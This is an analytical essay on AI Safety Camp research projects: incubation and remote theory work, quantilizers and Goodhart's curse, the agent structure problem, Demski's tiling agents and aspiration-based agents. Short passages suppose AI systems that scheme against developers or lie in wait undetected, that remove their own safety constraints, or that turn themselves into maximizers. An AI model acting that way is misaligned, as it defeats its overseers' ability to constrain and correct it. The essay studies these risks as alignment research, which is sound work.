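Theoretical projects cost little, which matters in a program with so little money. AI Safety Camp could not reimburse software subscriptions or cloud computing for its 9th edition, so empirical teams had to use small models or find computing elsewhere, while theoretical teams needed little beyond a shared document and video calls. The planned allowance of up to $1,000 per project for the 12th edition would reduce this advantage for small experiments, but large ones would still be too expensive.

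Spreading 120 hours over three months, instead of working them full-time in three weeks, may also help because it leaves more days for a stuck problem to sit at the back of someone's mind. Psychologists call this incubation, and there is some evidence for it. In *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod (2009) pooled the experiments on setting a problem aside and returning to it, and found that the break helped on average. It helped more when people had worked longer on the problem beforehand, and less when they filled the break with mentally demanding tasks.

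A camp participant who has barely learned the definitions has little to incubate, and one who is studying for a degree or has a technical job fills the breaks with demanding work. The experiments also mostly used short puzzles and breaks of minutes or hours, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a week between sessions on an unsolved problem. After a week away from a half-finished proof, it also takes time to remember where it stood. If that takes an hour each week, it uses up 12 of the 66 research hours. It is therefore unclear whether spreading out the hours helps or hurts on balance, and the answer probably differs between a lead who thinks about the problem all the time and a member who opens the document on Saturdays.

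The clearest argument for part-time work is that it lets in people who could not otherwise take part. Linsefors said that the camp already attracted established academics and software engineers who wanted to try AI safety research on the side, and that a part-time online program made this possible. For theory, a mathematician or physicist with a permanent job may contribute more than several students with free summers, because they skip the learning stage in the table. A participant in the 2021–22 edition commented on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that the format is much easier to join and implies a lower commitment, which suits people who want to test their fit. The same person found the camp less impactful than MATS, which did not surprise them because MATS is full-time and in person.

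Weekly meetings help people keep working. Chris Leong, who led the conceptual project on wise AI advisors, wrote on an AI Safety Camp fundraising page that the meetings kept him accountable and that he had several times finished work he would otherwise have put off until the next day. Steiner's interviewees also liked working in groups with some extra structure. Such structure probably matters more in theory than in experimental work, where a running experiment produces results even when nobody feels inspired. But weekly reports also reward visible progress. A member who has spent ten hours finding out that a definition does not work has done useful research but may feel that there is nothing to present, so the lead has to make clear that this counts.

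### What remote work changes for theory

Research on remote collaboration gives some reason for concern. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu analyzed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications. Teams spread over several cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, across fields, periods and team sizes. Members of remote teams tended to collaborate on late-stage technical tasks. They were less likely to conceive ideas or design research together, the work that a theoretical or conceptual team most needs to share.

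*Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, 2022) reports an experiment that supports this, in which pairs came up with ideas either in the same room or over video. The pairs on video produced fewer creative ideas but showed no sign of being worse at choosing which idea to pursue. If this holds for mathematics, a camp team would do better if members thought of candidate definitions alone and used the meeting to choose among them.

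Remote theory work can also go well, and the first "Polymath" project is a famous example. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem in combinatorics, working in the comments on his blog. The group, which included Terence Tao, had the core of a proof within about six weeks.

None of these findings applies directly to the camp. Lin and colleagues studied published teams of mostly professional researchers and measured breakthroughs, which hardly any three-month team of newcomers would achieve in any setting. Brucks and Levav used short tasks that involved no mathematics. Gowers's contributors already knew the field, two of them had won the Fields Medal, and nobody had to continue until a fixed date. His example shows that remote theoretical work is possible for experts who exchange a lot of text. The studies also compare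 remote teams with teams in one place, but most camp participants would otherwise have no team at all. The findings are better evidence about how a remote team should divide its work than about whether the camp should be remote.

Theorists who work remotely can't share a physical whiteboard. Two people at a board can point at a symbol, cross it out and try another while they talk, and most early work on a definition consists of attempts that nobody would bother to type. Online whiteboards exist, but writing equations with a mouse is slow, so many people present finished formulas instead. Remote teams do get a written record, which helps members who missed a meeting and makes people state claims precisely enough for others to check.

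Time zones limit how often a team can talk. AI Safety Camp recruits worldwide and mentions India as an example. In January, eight in the evening in San Francisco is half past nine the next morning in Bangalore, which works for two people, but a third in Berlin would have to join at five in the morning. Experimental work is easier to divide, because one person can run a test overnight and another can read the results. Someone stuck on a lemma usually needs to talk it through, and a scattered team may not meet again for days.

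The loss of informal talk is harder to measure, but the first camp gives a rough comparison. The participants on Gran Canaria had eight and a half working days together, or about 68 hours at eight hours a day, plus meals and evenings. Remote members who meet for an hour and a half a week have more time for the project, but they spend only 18 hours together over 12 weeks, roughly a quarter as many.

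Gavin Leech, a camp alumnus who went on to co-found the research firm Arb, thought much of the benefit came from being around other people. He mainly got a "hero licence" from the camp, by which he meant social encouragement and less uncertainty about whether he could do this work. He guessed that this works twenty times better in person, and that perhaps a quarter of his cohort needed such encouragement at all. He would also give the camp somewhat less credit for helping these people, since independence and conviction are so valuable in research. His view is compatible with what Steiner heard, because people who have only worked remotely cannot easily say what they missed. It may apply especially to theorists, who can work for weeks without any result that shows they are on the right track.

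As a partial remedy, AI Safety Camp let leads in its 10th edition stay at the EA Hotel, a residence in Blackpool, England, for people working on altruistic projects, and choose team members who could join them there. Few people who are working or studying for a degree are free to move there for a few months.

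## The soft optimization projects, 2023 to 2025

Two camp teams worked on soft optimization, the idea of limiting how hard an AI system pursues its goal. In the 8th edition, Jeremy Gillen led a team that studied the theory. Two years later, in the 10th edition, Benjamin Kolb, a member of that team, led a second team that implemented several methods in code and compared them.

### Goodhart's curse

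Developers can rarely specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it on a measure that roughly tracks what they want. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb's proposal for the 10th edition, gives the example of a language model that learned to summarize text. Its developers trained a second model to predict which summaries people would prefer, then rewarded the first model for scoring well. The predictions were slightly off, especially for text unlike the training examples. Because there are so many possible summaries, the search for high scores found ones whose predicted scores were far too high, and the "optimal" summaries were rather poor.

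This is Goodhart's curse, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Even a measure that is right on average can mislead whoever maximizes it, because searching for the highest score also favors options that the measure overrates.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of 2,000 plans. Half are familiar, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and their scores are exactly right. The other 1,000 are strange, and all of them are worth 0. Ten of these score 20 by mistake and the rest score about −0.2, so the errors cancel out on average. An agent that takes the plan with the highest score expects 20 and gets 0, although only one plan in 200 has a badly wrong score. An agent that looked at only 50 plans at random would usually do better, because it would miss all ten overrated plans about 78 percent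 of the time and would then usually end up with a plan worth more than 9.

A better measure would help but would not solve the whole problem. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its stated objective, however well developers state it, because errors of approximation, estimation and optimization are unavoidable. Soft optimization mainly addresses the gap between the measure and what people want. The question is how to limit the search without giving up most of its benefit.

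### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a simple answer called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted policy, a way of choosing actions that people already consider reasonably safe, such as imitating a careful human. It ranks the actions by the measure, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of what the trusted policy would do, and picks one of these at random, in the same proportions as the trusted policy. With *q* = 1 it follows the trusted policy, and as *q* shrinks toward zero it turns into a full maximizer.

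The bound follows in two steps. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action *a*. The quantilizer takes each action it has kept with probability *p*(*a*)/*q*, since dividing by *q* makes the probabilities add up to one again. It takes every other action with probability zero. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Adding this up over all harmful actions gives

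P(harm under the quantilizer) ≤ P(harm under the trusted policy) / *q*.

If the trusted policy does something harmful once in 10,000 choices and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000. That worst case occurs when all the harmful actions score in the top tenth. The bound holds however wrong the measure is, but it requires the trusted policy to be safe, and it is useless once *q* is as small as the trusted policy's rate of harm.

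The table applies this to the 2,000 plans, with a trusted policy that picks one at random.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a plan that wrongly scores 20 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 5% | 8.6 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Full maximizer | 100% | 0 |

Both quantilizers reach the bound exactly because the ten bad plans have the highest scores. In the table, the agent does much better than the trusted policy at *q* = 0.1 but loses almost half of that value at *q* = 0.01. The theory gives no rule for how far to lower *q*.

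Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one in 1,000 chance of harm, it has a 63 percent chance of doing harm at least once, compared with about 10 percent for the trusted policy. The problem is worse if the choices build on each other. An agent that quantilizes each of ten consecutive steps with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. A quantilizer therefore has to choose among whole courses of action, which is much harder to compute.

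### What Gillen's team set out to do and what it did

Gillen had already argued that an agent should know how reliable its measure is and limit its optimization accordingly, for example by setting *q* from a bound on the measure's error. For the 8th edition, he recruited Kolb, Simon Fischer, Juan Azcarreta Ortiz, Danilo Naiff and Cecilia Wood to study variants of the quantilizer, starting from the intuition that uncertainty about goals is a reason to optimize softly.

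The team soon moved away from this plan. According to its final summary for AI Safety Camp, it spent most of its hours on basic and philosophical questions about what agents are, and on small made-up cases of Goodhart's curse. The difficulty with the plan was that if an agent has accurate beliefs about what people want, including how far to trust its measure, then maximizing expected value under those beliefs is always best, and the agent has no reason to be soft. Before comparing quantilizers, the team had to work out what kind of ignorance would make one worth using.

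Fischer, Kolb and colleagues (2023) published the results on June 27 as *AISC team report*. They write *V* for the true value of an action and *U* for its score, and assume that *U* equals *V* plus an error that averages zero. *U* and *V* then have the same average for an action chosen in advance, but *V* averages less than *U* for the action with the highest *U*, because choosing by score favors actions with positive errors.

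An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, can correct for this. It maximizes the expected value of *V* given the scores it has seen, rather than maximizing *U*. This estimate stays right on average even for the action that comes out best, because it allows for the chance that a high score is mostly error. In the example with 2,000 plans, a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs knows that a plan scoring 20 is worthless, so it takes the best familiar plan and gets 10, compared with 8.6 for the quantilizer.

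Such an agent needs to know how the errors behave, and it usually can't. If it wrongly believed that a score of 20 was right 60 percent of the time, it would value those plans at 12, choose one and get nothing. The team built on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, in which Abram Demski made a similar point and withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves this form of the problem. The team argued that accurate beliefs are out of reach because starting beliefs are hard to specify, especially since the best-looking actions tend to be ones that nobody has data about, and because the exact calculation is usually too long to carry out.

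An agent that maximizes expected value under estimated beliefs is thus still maximizing an approximation, which was the original problem. The team called this a second-level Goodhart's law. Adding beliefs about how wrong the first beliefs might be only moves the problem up a level. The team's stated intuition, which it did not prove, was that extra levels don't help, because if they did, the agent must have stated its original beliefs poorly.

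### The toy examples

Most of the report consists of small worked cases. In each one, the team chose distributions for the true values and errors, then calculated the expected true value of an action at each possible score. If the expected value keeps rising with the score, a higher score is always a sign of a better action. If it levels off or falls, maximizing the score is a mistake.

In the first case, the team compared error distributions with thinner tails, where very large errors are rarer, and fatter tails, where they are more common. Only some combinations kept the curve from rising without limit. The team found this consistent with a result by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, who had analyzed a very similar question shortly before.

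In the second case, the error was normally distributed, but its spread was random and differed from action to action. Beyond a certain point, higher scores now meant lower expected value, and at very high scores the expected value fell back to the average of all actions. An extreme score most likely comes from an action whose score is nearly pure noise, so it is almost no guide to the action's worth. In a third case, the team stretched the errors much further to make the effect stronger.

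The team called its oddest example "Goodhart's rollercoaster". Errors in the score cluster around −1, 0 and 1, while true values are spread evenly over a range, for example from −0.5 to 0.5. With that range, a score just below 0.5 most likely comes from a very good action with almost no error, while a score just above 0.5 most likely comes from a very bad action with an error of about 1. The expected value therefore drops sharply in the middle of the scale and then climbs again, so soft optimization can't always rely on avoiding extreme scores.

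The last case came closest to the original plan. Safe actions had true values close to the average, while unsafe actions had widely scattered true values and scores that were poor guides to those values. An agent with ideal beliefs could tell the two kinds apart and avoid the unsafe ones. An agent with estimated beliefs still suffered from Goodhart's curse, which the team said led it to consider soft optimizers. The team had now reached the question it started with, but had no time left to answer it.

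The report also has two results that fit less well with the rest. One is that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks in small random steps, already acts as a soft optimizer if the step size stays constant. It wanders around the best solution instead of settling there, and with many parameters it rarely gets very close. The team noted that real training uses more complicated methods and only conjectured that the same holds for them. Even if it does, the result concerns how softly training searches for a model, and the trained model may still pursue its goals as hard as it can.

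The other result restates the quantilizer. Taylor's version ranks the actions and samples from the best ones. The team's version samples from the trusted policy, restricted to actions whose score passes a threshold. This works for continuous actions, where a ranked list makes little sense. It also led the team to observe that when actions have many dimensions, a quantilizer may almost always pick one that barely passes the threshold. Similarly, nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, and in 1,000 dimensions only about 0.004 percent is within 99 percent of the radius. The team was unsure whether real actions have this kind of geometry.

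The team concluded that Bayesian reasoning can overcome Goodhart's law, but that wrong beliefs can make the problem return. It said it was confused about what conditions correct starting beliefs must satisfy, and called the topic "very philosophical". The first part of the conclusion was largely known from Demski's post, and researchers on "cautious" reinforcement learning had already studied agents that allow for errors in their model of the world. The new parts are mostly the examples and the restated quantilizer. The team said it was still working on experiments comparing soft optimization with the naive Bayesian approach.

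### The dispute over person-weeks

Seven months later, the report came up in the argument over whether to fund the camp. Thomas Kwa, who coauthored the result on fat-tailed errors, had questioned Ellen's posts and the camp's conceptual focus in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. Ellen asked critics to look at what the teams had written. Kwa answered that he had neither the time nor the expertise to judge most of it, but could judge the soft optimization report because it cited his own post and he knew Gillen.

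He thought the team's work was a bit lower in quality and volume than his own post, which had taken nine person-weeks and which he did not consider quite good enough to publish or pursue. He estimated the team's effort at 24 person-weeks, assuming four people working half-time for 12 weeks, plus some of Gillen's time. He added that he had no training in probability theory or statistics himself, but had been lucky to find a topic that did not need it.

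A member of the team replied that this was a significant overestimate and guessed 12 to 15 person-weeks, based on having worked around ten hours a week. The member said the team had been beginners who spent a lot of time learning about the topic, and that they had done fine and learned a lot, but working part-time had been difficult. The member thought people who judge the camp's research should take the part-time format into account.

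The member's figure fits the camp's rules much better. Half-time work means 20 hours a week, twice what the camp asked for. At ten hours a week for 12 weeks, four people put in 12 person-weeks and five put in 15. The member's range matches these two team sizes, since four members besides Gillen signed the report and the camp listed five. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Charlie Steiner spoke of about a hundred hours of work, which comes to between 10 and 12.5 person-weeks if each of four or five people did that much. Gillen's time would add perhaps three more, but Kwa also left it out of his 24.

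Kwa's point still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. By his numbers, the team spent 2.7 times as long as he did on a slightly weaker post, and by the member's numbers it spent 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If meetings, reading and the final write-up took nearly half the hours, as in the rough budget for a typical team, the team may have had only six or seven person-weeks for research, during which the members still had to learn the subject. It isn't clear whether Kwa included such hours in his nine person-weeks. A post slightly weaker than his seems a respectable result for beginners.

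Kwa's comparison is also only one person's judgment, although he was modest about his own work and knew the topic better than almost any other likely reader of the report. His low opinion of his own post turned out to be a poor forecast, since he and others later extended the idea to the training of language models, in work that Kolb linked to in his proposal. If Kwa misjudged his own post within a few months of writing it, it is hard to put much weight on early verdicts about the team's.

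### Kolb's experiments

When Kolb applied to lead a project, he was writing a master's thesis on methods that treat reinforcement learning as inferring which behavior probably led to a good outcome. He credited the 2023 project as his inspiration, but his *Scalable Soft Optimization* is quite different. It is mainly a plan for software, with theory only where the software requires it.

Kolb applied the quantilizer to whole trajectories, meaning everything the agent does from start to finish, which avoided the multiplication of risk from quantilizing each step. If *β* is a threshold for the total reward and *q* is the chance that the trusted policy reaches it, the agent should follow each trajectory that reaches *β* with probability *p*/*q*, where *p* is the trajectory's probability under the trusted policy, and never follow the others. This is almost the same as the 2023 team's restated quantilizer,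 with rewards in place of losses. Kolb did not say he took it from there, and it is a natural way to state the idea, but the similarity suggests that a side result was the most useful part of the earlier project.

A sharp threshold is bad for training, because an agent far below it gets no hint about how to improve. Kolb therefore replaced it with a smooth curve. In the simplest version, the agent trains on the logarithm of σ(*r* − *β*), where *r* is the total reward and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An agent that improves from five points below the threshold to the threshold gains about 4.3, but improving by another five points adds only 0.7. Further improvement adds almost nothing, so the agent has little reason to look for the extreme scores where errors are most likely.

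Two difficulties remained. Since the threshold applies to the total reward, the agent has to keep track of what it has already collected, which ordinary methods may not do. And if the environment is partly random, the agent doesn't control the whole trajectory, so acting as if the outcome will be good can lead it to take foolish risks or sometimes avoid sensible ones. Kolb expected an existing correction to prevent most of the risk-seeking, but thought a full solution would take more work.

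The natural comparison was with the method that developers of language models already use. They subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original behavior, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The resulting policy multiplies each trajectory's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward and has no fixed ceiling like the quantilizer's 1/*q*. In the example with 2,000 plans, no strength of penalty gives an average true value above about 4.5, compared with 8.6 for the quantilizer at *q* = 0.1. The example favors the quantilizer because it has a few enormous errors, and the gap could shrink or reverse if small errors were spread over all the plans.

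Kolb asked for two or three team members and got four: Alim Gumran, Ammar Shaikh, Abhay Dayal Mathur and Jonathan Bostock. He proposed two kinds of test. The first would use standard reinforcement learning tasks with deliberate loopholes in the reward, so that the team would know both the faulty reward and the true one. The second would use small language models trained on a reward model's scores, perhaps with a larger reward model representing what people want.

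According to AI Safety Camp, the team found one suitable setup of each kind, and its versions of quantilization outperformed the KL method in both. This is encouraging, since the team noted that people like the idea of quantilization but have rarely tested it. The evidence is still limited, because there were only two setups and the summary does not give the size of the improvement. The team also developed the winning method itself, and a comparison like this depends heavily on how much effort goes into tuning the baseline.

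The team also reported that setups with a suitable trusted policy were hard to find, which may be its most important result. Language models come with one, since the model before reinforcement learning already writes mostly harmless text. In other tasks the obvious choice is an agent that acts at random, but it hardly ever does anything useful. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row with four options each, random behavior succeeds about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer then needs a *q* of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the bound allows harm to be a million times as likely as under random behavior.

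The 2023 team did not have to find a trusted policy, because on paper it is just a symbol. The experiments required a real one, and they showed that the guarantee is most useful where people already have an AI system whose ordinary behavior they trust. Testing also required a known true objective, so the experiments could not address what an agent should believe when nobody can state the objective, the question that had stopped the earlier team. Kolb listed Bayesian neural networks, which represent their own uncertainty, as a possible later direction. Another member of the 2023 team took up aspiration-based agents, a related design that aims for a target instead of a maximum.

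## Agent-foundations teams led by a researcher with an agenda

Jeremy Gillen's team spent most of its time working out its research question. Four other leads (Alex Altair, Abram Demski, Jobst Heitzig and Johannes Mayer) arrived with their own research programs, so their teams could start from problems the leads had already thought about at length. All four problems were much too large for one edition of the camp.

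### Altair and the agent structure problem

In the 9th edition, Altair, an independent researcher and former MIRI fellow, led six people in studying whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. According to *Agent structure problem*, a page on the wiki of Altair's research group, Scott Garrabrant had already written a short post about the idea in 2019. It became better known when John Wentworth described his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress.

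*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes agent behavior as steering the world toward a particular kind of outcome, away from what would otherwise have happened. If something does this in many different environments, it is natural to infer, though nobody has proved, that it contains a model of the world, a way of planning, and some representation of what it wants. The team used these three parts as its working definition of agent structure.

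A proof would matter for safety because many arguments about dangerous AI rely on informal estimates of how many of the models that training could produce are of a particular kind, such as models that scheme against their developers. Altair wanted to turn such estimates into mathematics. He thought a disproof would be just as exciting, since either result would make people less confused about agents.

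### The theorem Altair's team wanted

Altair set up the problem as two machines that exchange bits. In each step the environment sends an observation, 0 or 1, to the policy (his neutral word for a thing that may or may not be an agent). The policy updates its memory and answers with an action, also 0 or 1, and the environment changes accordingly. Now run every policy from a large class in every environment from another large class for *t* steps, score the results, and discard the policies that did badly. The theorem would give a minimum degree of agent structure for those that remain:

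struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, *δ*, *n*)

for every policy π whose score is within *δ* of the ideal and whose description is no longer than *n*. The function struct runs from 0, for no agent structure, to 1, for an ideal agent. The inequality is trivially true if ε always equals 1, so the real claim is that ε approaches 0 as *t* grows and *δ* shrinks. (Altair wrote that *δ* goes to infinity, which must be a slip, since he had just defined it as a shortfall.)

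The environments have to be varied, or a policy can succeed with a simple trick. In mazes without loops, for example, a policy that follows the left-hand wall will always reach the exit without modeling or planning.

The conjecture limits description length to rule out giant lookup tables. For any agent, a table could list every possible sequence of observations and the action the agent would take after each. The table would behave exactly like the agent but contain no model, plan or goal, so without some further condition the conjecture is false. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in 1981 to argue that behavior alone cannot prove intelligence.

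Such a table grows exponentially, however. With one bit of observation per step, it needs 2 + 4 + … + 2^*t* rows, or 2^(*t*+1) − 2. That makes 2,046 rows after ten steps and about two billion after thirty. A limit with room for a million rows therefore excludes the full table from the 19th step on. The limit cannot be too strict either, because a program too short to contain an agent will not perform well, which would leave no policy to prove anything about.

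Altair also considered requiring robustness. A finite table has no rows for situations its maker did not foresee, so it should fail in a larger class of environments, whereas a real agent might generalize.

Neither condition settles the matter. If a shorter program reproduces the table's behavior, that program passes the length test, and the theorem then depends on whether every such program must look like an agent. A shorter program might instead be a large collection of rules of thumb. The formalism makes this central problem easier to see but does not solve it.

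In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that stays close to optimal under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Altair was looking for this kind of result, but it covers only one of the three parts, not planning or values. One participant in the discussion under his post also found the result's assumptions fairly limiting.

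It is also unclear what would count as a counterexample. In the discussion of Wentworth's version, someone suggested a nuclear bomb, which very reliably steers distant objects into disorder, and a virus, which steers a whole population toward coughing. Neither has a plan, but they don't clearly refute the conjecture, because disorder is not a narrow target and one could argue that some planner must have built the virus.

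Even with a proved theorem, the method would miss an agent hidden inside a policy if that agent did not affect performance during the test, according to a reply to a reader's question. Such agents would presumably include a scheming model that waits for an opportunity.

### What the camp contributed to Altair's work

By Altair's account, the team worked a few hours a week, and the project was too short to find and prove a theorem. Six members working the camp's minimum of five hours a week for 15 weeks would have worked 450 hours, or a little over 11 person-weeks, including meetings. The team worked on more basic questions instead. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* lists some, such as what a planning module could look like, how planning relates to search, and what exactly a heuristic is.

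Altair published the post under his own name on April 30, 2024, just after the edition ended, and thanked the members. He wrote that most of the objects in the inequality, including struct, had a type (what kind of thing goes in and what comes out) but no definition. He declined to call the statement a conjecture because a conjecture has to be either true or false. He listed the choices that would make it one, such as whether time is discrete, whether the environments are random, and whether to score policies by expected utility or only by a ranking of outcomes.

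He now leads Dovetail, a small agent-foundations group. Its *Contributors* page listed five people in May 2025. One of them, Alfred Harwood, has a PhD in physics and became interested in agent foundations as a member of Altair's team in the 9th edition. Another, Dalcy Ku, worked with Matthias Mayer on factored space models in the 10th edition. The group still works on the agent structure problem and has also taken up a related one, finding a formal test for whether a system contains an agent. According to *Defining agents*, a page on its wiki, such a test would probably have to locate the system's world model and values, which would also help people interpret AI systems.

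The camp's main contribution to Dovetail was one recruit. For the post, it gave Altair a team to think the problem through with. The problem came from Garrabrant and Wentworth, and Altair had already worked on related questions as a MIRI fellow. Harwood is the clearest gain, because he says his interest began with the camp.

### Demski and the question of trust

Altair's setup separates the policy from its environment, so nothing in the environment can change the policy. Demski, by contrast, studies agents that can rewrite themselves or build successors, and asks which of their properties would survive.

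In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), his proposal for the 10th edition, Demski calls the agent that makes a change the predecessor and the resulting agent the successor. A set of properties "tiles" if, whenever both agents have these properties, the predecessor never makes a change that removes them. If an AI system's safety constraints do not tile, the system would remove them if it could, so its developers are in effect working against it. Demski therefore wants constraints that tile even in systems that are not meant to modify themselves.

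A standard decision theory puzzle shows how a sensible-looking property can fail to tile. A reliable predictor will toss a coin tomorrow. If it lands tails, the predictor will ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor will pay the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Today, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, so an agent that always acts on its latest information refuses. But today the same agent would rather rewrite itself into one that pays, which means that acting on one's latest information does not tile.

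Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this by having the agent follow the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin landed. Such an agent pays and has no reason to rewrite itself. Demski says tiling rules out most existing decision theories, and he wanted the team to develop variants of UDT and prove tiling theorems for them.

Quantilizers, the softly optimizing agents that Gillen's and Kolb's teams studied, have a similar problem. In the example with 2,000 plans, a quantilizer that keeps the best tenth gets an average score of 9.6, while a full maximizer gets 20, although its plan is worthless. The quantilizer would therefore score higher by turning itself into a maximizer. Demski considers soft optimization a critical safety tool and lists making it tile among his open problems.

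### Trusting a mind that one cannot predict

Avoiding harmful changes is mostly a matter of trust, because an agent that expects its successor to choose well has no reason to interfere. Trust would be easy if the agent could predict everything its successor will do, but this is unrealistic because the successor will have thought for longer and may be more capable.

Earlier researchers at MIRI had used "reflective oracles" to model agents that reason about themselves. These oracles let a computation look up the result of any other computation, including its own. An agent with such an oracle can predict its successor's choices exactly, so it avoids the hard part of the problem. No physical computer seems able to provide one.

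A more promising tool is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, which describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it eventually trusts its later self, in the sense that

today's expectation of *X* ≈ today's expectation of its later expectation of *X*.

Suppose the reasoner thinks that by next week it will give a statement a probability of either 80 or 40 percent, and considers both equally likely. It must then give the statement about 60 percent now. It cannot consider the statement unlikely now and also expect to consider it likely later. The reasoner trusts its future judgment without knowing which of the two figures it will reach.

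The result covers beliefs, but tiling also requires trust in decisions. Demski knew of one limited tiling theorem for a decision theory based on logical induction and thought the easiest new theorems to prove were in this area. He warned that even a complete solution there might reveal little about when people can trust AI systems, because it would mainly apply to systems whose values are fully specified. He listed three further problems: people are unsure what they want, disagree with each other, and may not use the same concepts as the machine.

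Another program, MATS, took on part of this agenda. Its mentor page, *Abram Demski*, describes the question of when one logical inductor should trust another, where the first represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the second represents the progress of AI.

### The *Understanding Trust* paper

Demski had drafted the paper in 2024, before the team existed, for ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment. In it he set out the approach and analyzed when an agent would choose to change itself. To simplify the analysis, he treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects the agent knows with certainty. The agent then only has to compare the future with a change to the future without it, and it stays as it is if no change looks better by its present standards.

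In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski describes how he relaxed this assumption in a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, for the 2025 conference. In that paper, the agent estimates that any action has some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to reality, where a robot can damage itself by working near its own power supply without touching its code. If an errand is worth 10 but has a 1 percent chance of destroying a future worth 2,000, the agent expects to lose 20 for a gain of 10. A theory that covers only deliberate self-modification would leave out this loss. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement.

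He thinks tiling results need a lot more work before they are realistic enough to give advice that isn't already obvious. When he wrote the proposal, he knew of no one else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so.

Readers disagreed about how much of the theory is needed for safety. One suggested assuming a learning algorithm whose fixed top level improves the rest of the system but never itself, because its good behavior might be easier to establish. Demski replied that people who do not understand the algorithm cannot rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. The two seem to disagree mainly about whether a system's top level can limit everything beneath it, and neither had a theorem about that.

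### Lectures and tutorials as a way to run a theory team

Demski's four team members in the 10th edition were Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport. He gave a talk on his research nearly every week and met each member individually. Outsiders could join the talks through a video link he posted in *Lecture Series on Tiling Agents #2*, and a few came regularly.

This arrangement suits a subject that, as Demski put it, had many unpublished results and ideas, because newcomers can't learn those by reading. A lecture can explain the background to four people at once, and the tutorials show who has misunderstood it. People who are stuck can also say so more easily in a private tutorial than in front of the whole team.

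Teaching takes a lot of the lead's time. If a lecture lasts an hour and a half and a tutorial an hour, Demski taught live for 5.5 hours a week, not counting preparation. That is more than half of the ten hours that leads had to commit. He had no funding for the project when he wrote the proposal, but later obtained grants and donations that paid for his research in 2025.

Under the same assumptions, each member gets 30 hours of teaching over 12 weeks. If the lecture replaces the team meeting in the rough budget for a typical team and nothing else changes, each member has 54 of 120 hours left to work on the problem. The four members have 216 hours in total, or 5.4 person-weeks, and they are still learning the subject during that time.

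Demski hoped to publish recordings of his lectures so that later students could also benefit from the time he spent on them. He dislikes listening to himself talk, which made it hard to edit the recordings or even check other people's edits. By January 2026 he had put two videos online with minimal editing and promised more. A lead who plans to reuse lectures should probably give the editing to a team member at the start.

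According to AI Safety Camp, all four members helped revise the paper, and Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors. Demski called the paper both an input and an output of the project because a draft already existed. The members improved an argument, but no source credits them with a new theorem.

The group kept meeting after the program ended. In *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations*, from April 2025, Demski wrote that most of the team planned to continue every Thursday. AI Safety Camp later named Hsia and Malov, who was not a co-author, as the members who still met with him regularly. The weekly meetings were still running in January 2026 and were open to newcomers.

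### Heitzig's agents with targets

Unlike Demski, who asks whether a safe property would last, Heitzig asks which property to build in. He is a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and thinks agents should not maximize anything that represents what people want. His project in the 9th edition, "SatisfIA", was about agents that aim at a target instead.

Such a target is called an aspiration. In the simplest case, it is a range, and the agent must act so that the expected total of some measure falls within it. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each situation. It then chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and sets a new target for each situation that may follow, so that the new targets average out to the original one.

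Suppose an aspiration-based agent has a target of 5 and two options. The first leads to a situation where it can get between 0 and 4, and the second to one where it can get between 3 and 20. It can take the second option and aim for 5, or toss a coin to choose an option and aim for 4 after the first or 6 after the second, for an average of 5. A maximizer would have to take the second option and aim for 20. Because the aspiration-based agent has many acceptable plans, its designers can add a rule for choosing among them, such as preferring the plan that changes the world least.

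Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver published an algorithm of this kind in 2024 for goals that involve several measures. Fischer had been on Gillen's team in the 8th edition.

Unlike a quantilizer, such an agent does not need a trusted policy, which Kolb's team found very hard to obtain. It also has no reason to turn itself into a maximizer, because a total of 20 misses a target of 5. But the target does not make the measure accurate, so the agent may choose a bad plan that happens to score 5. Only the extra rule for choosing among plans can prevent this. The agent also needs a world model good enough to calculate what it can reach.

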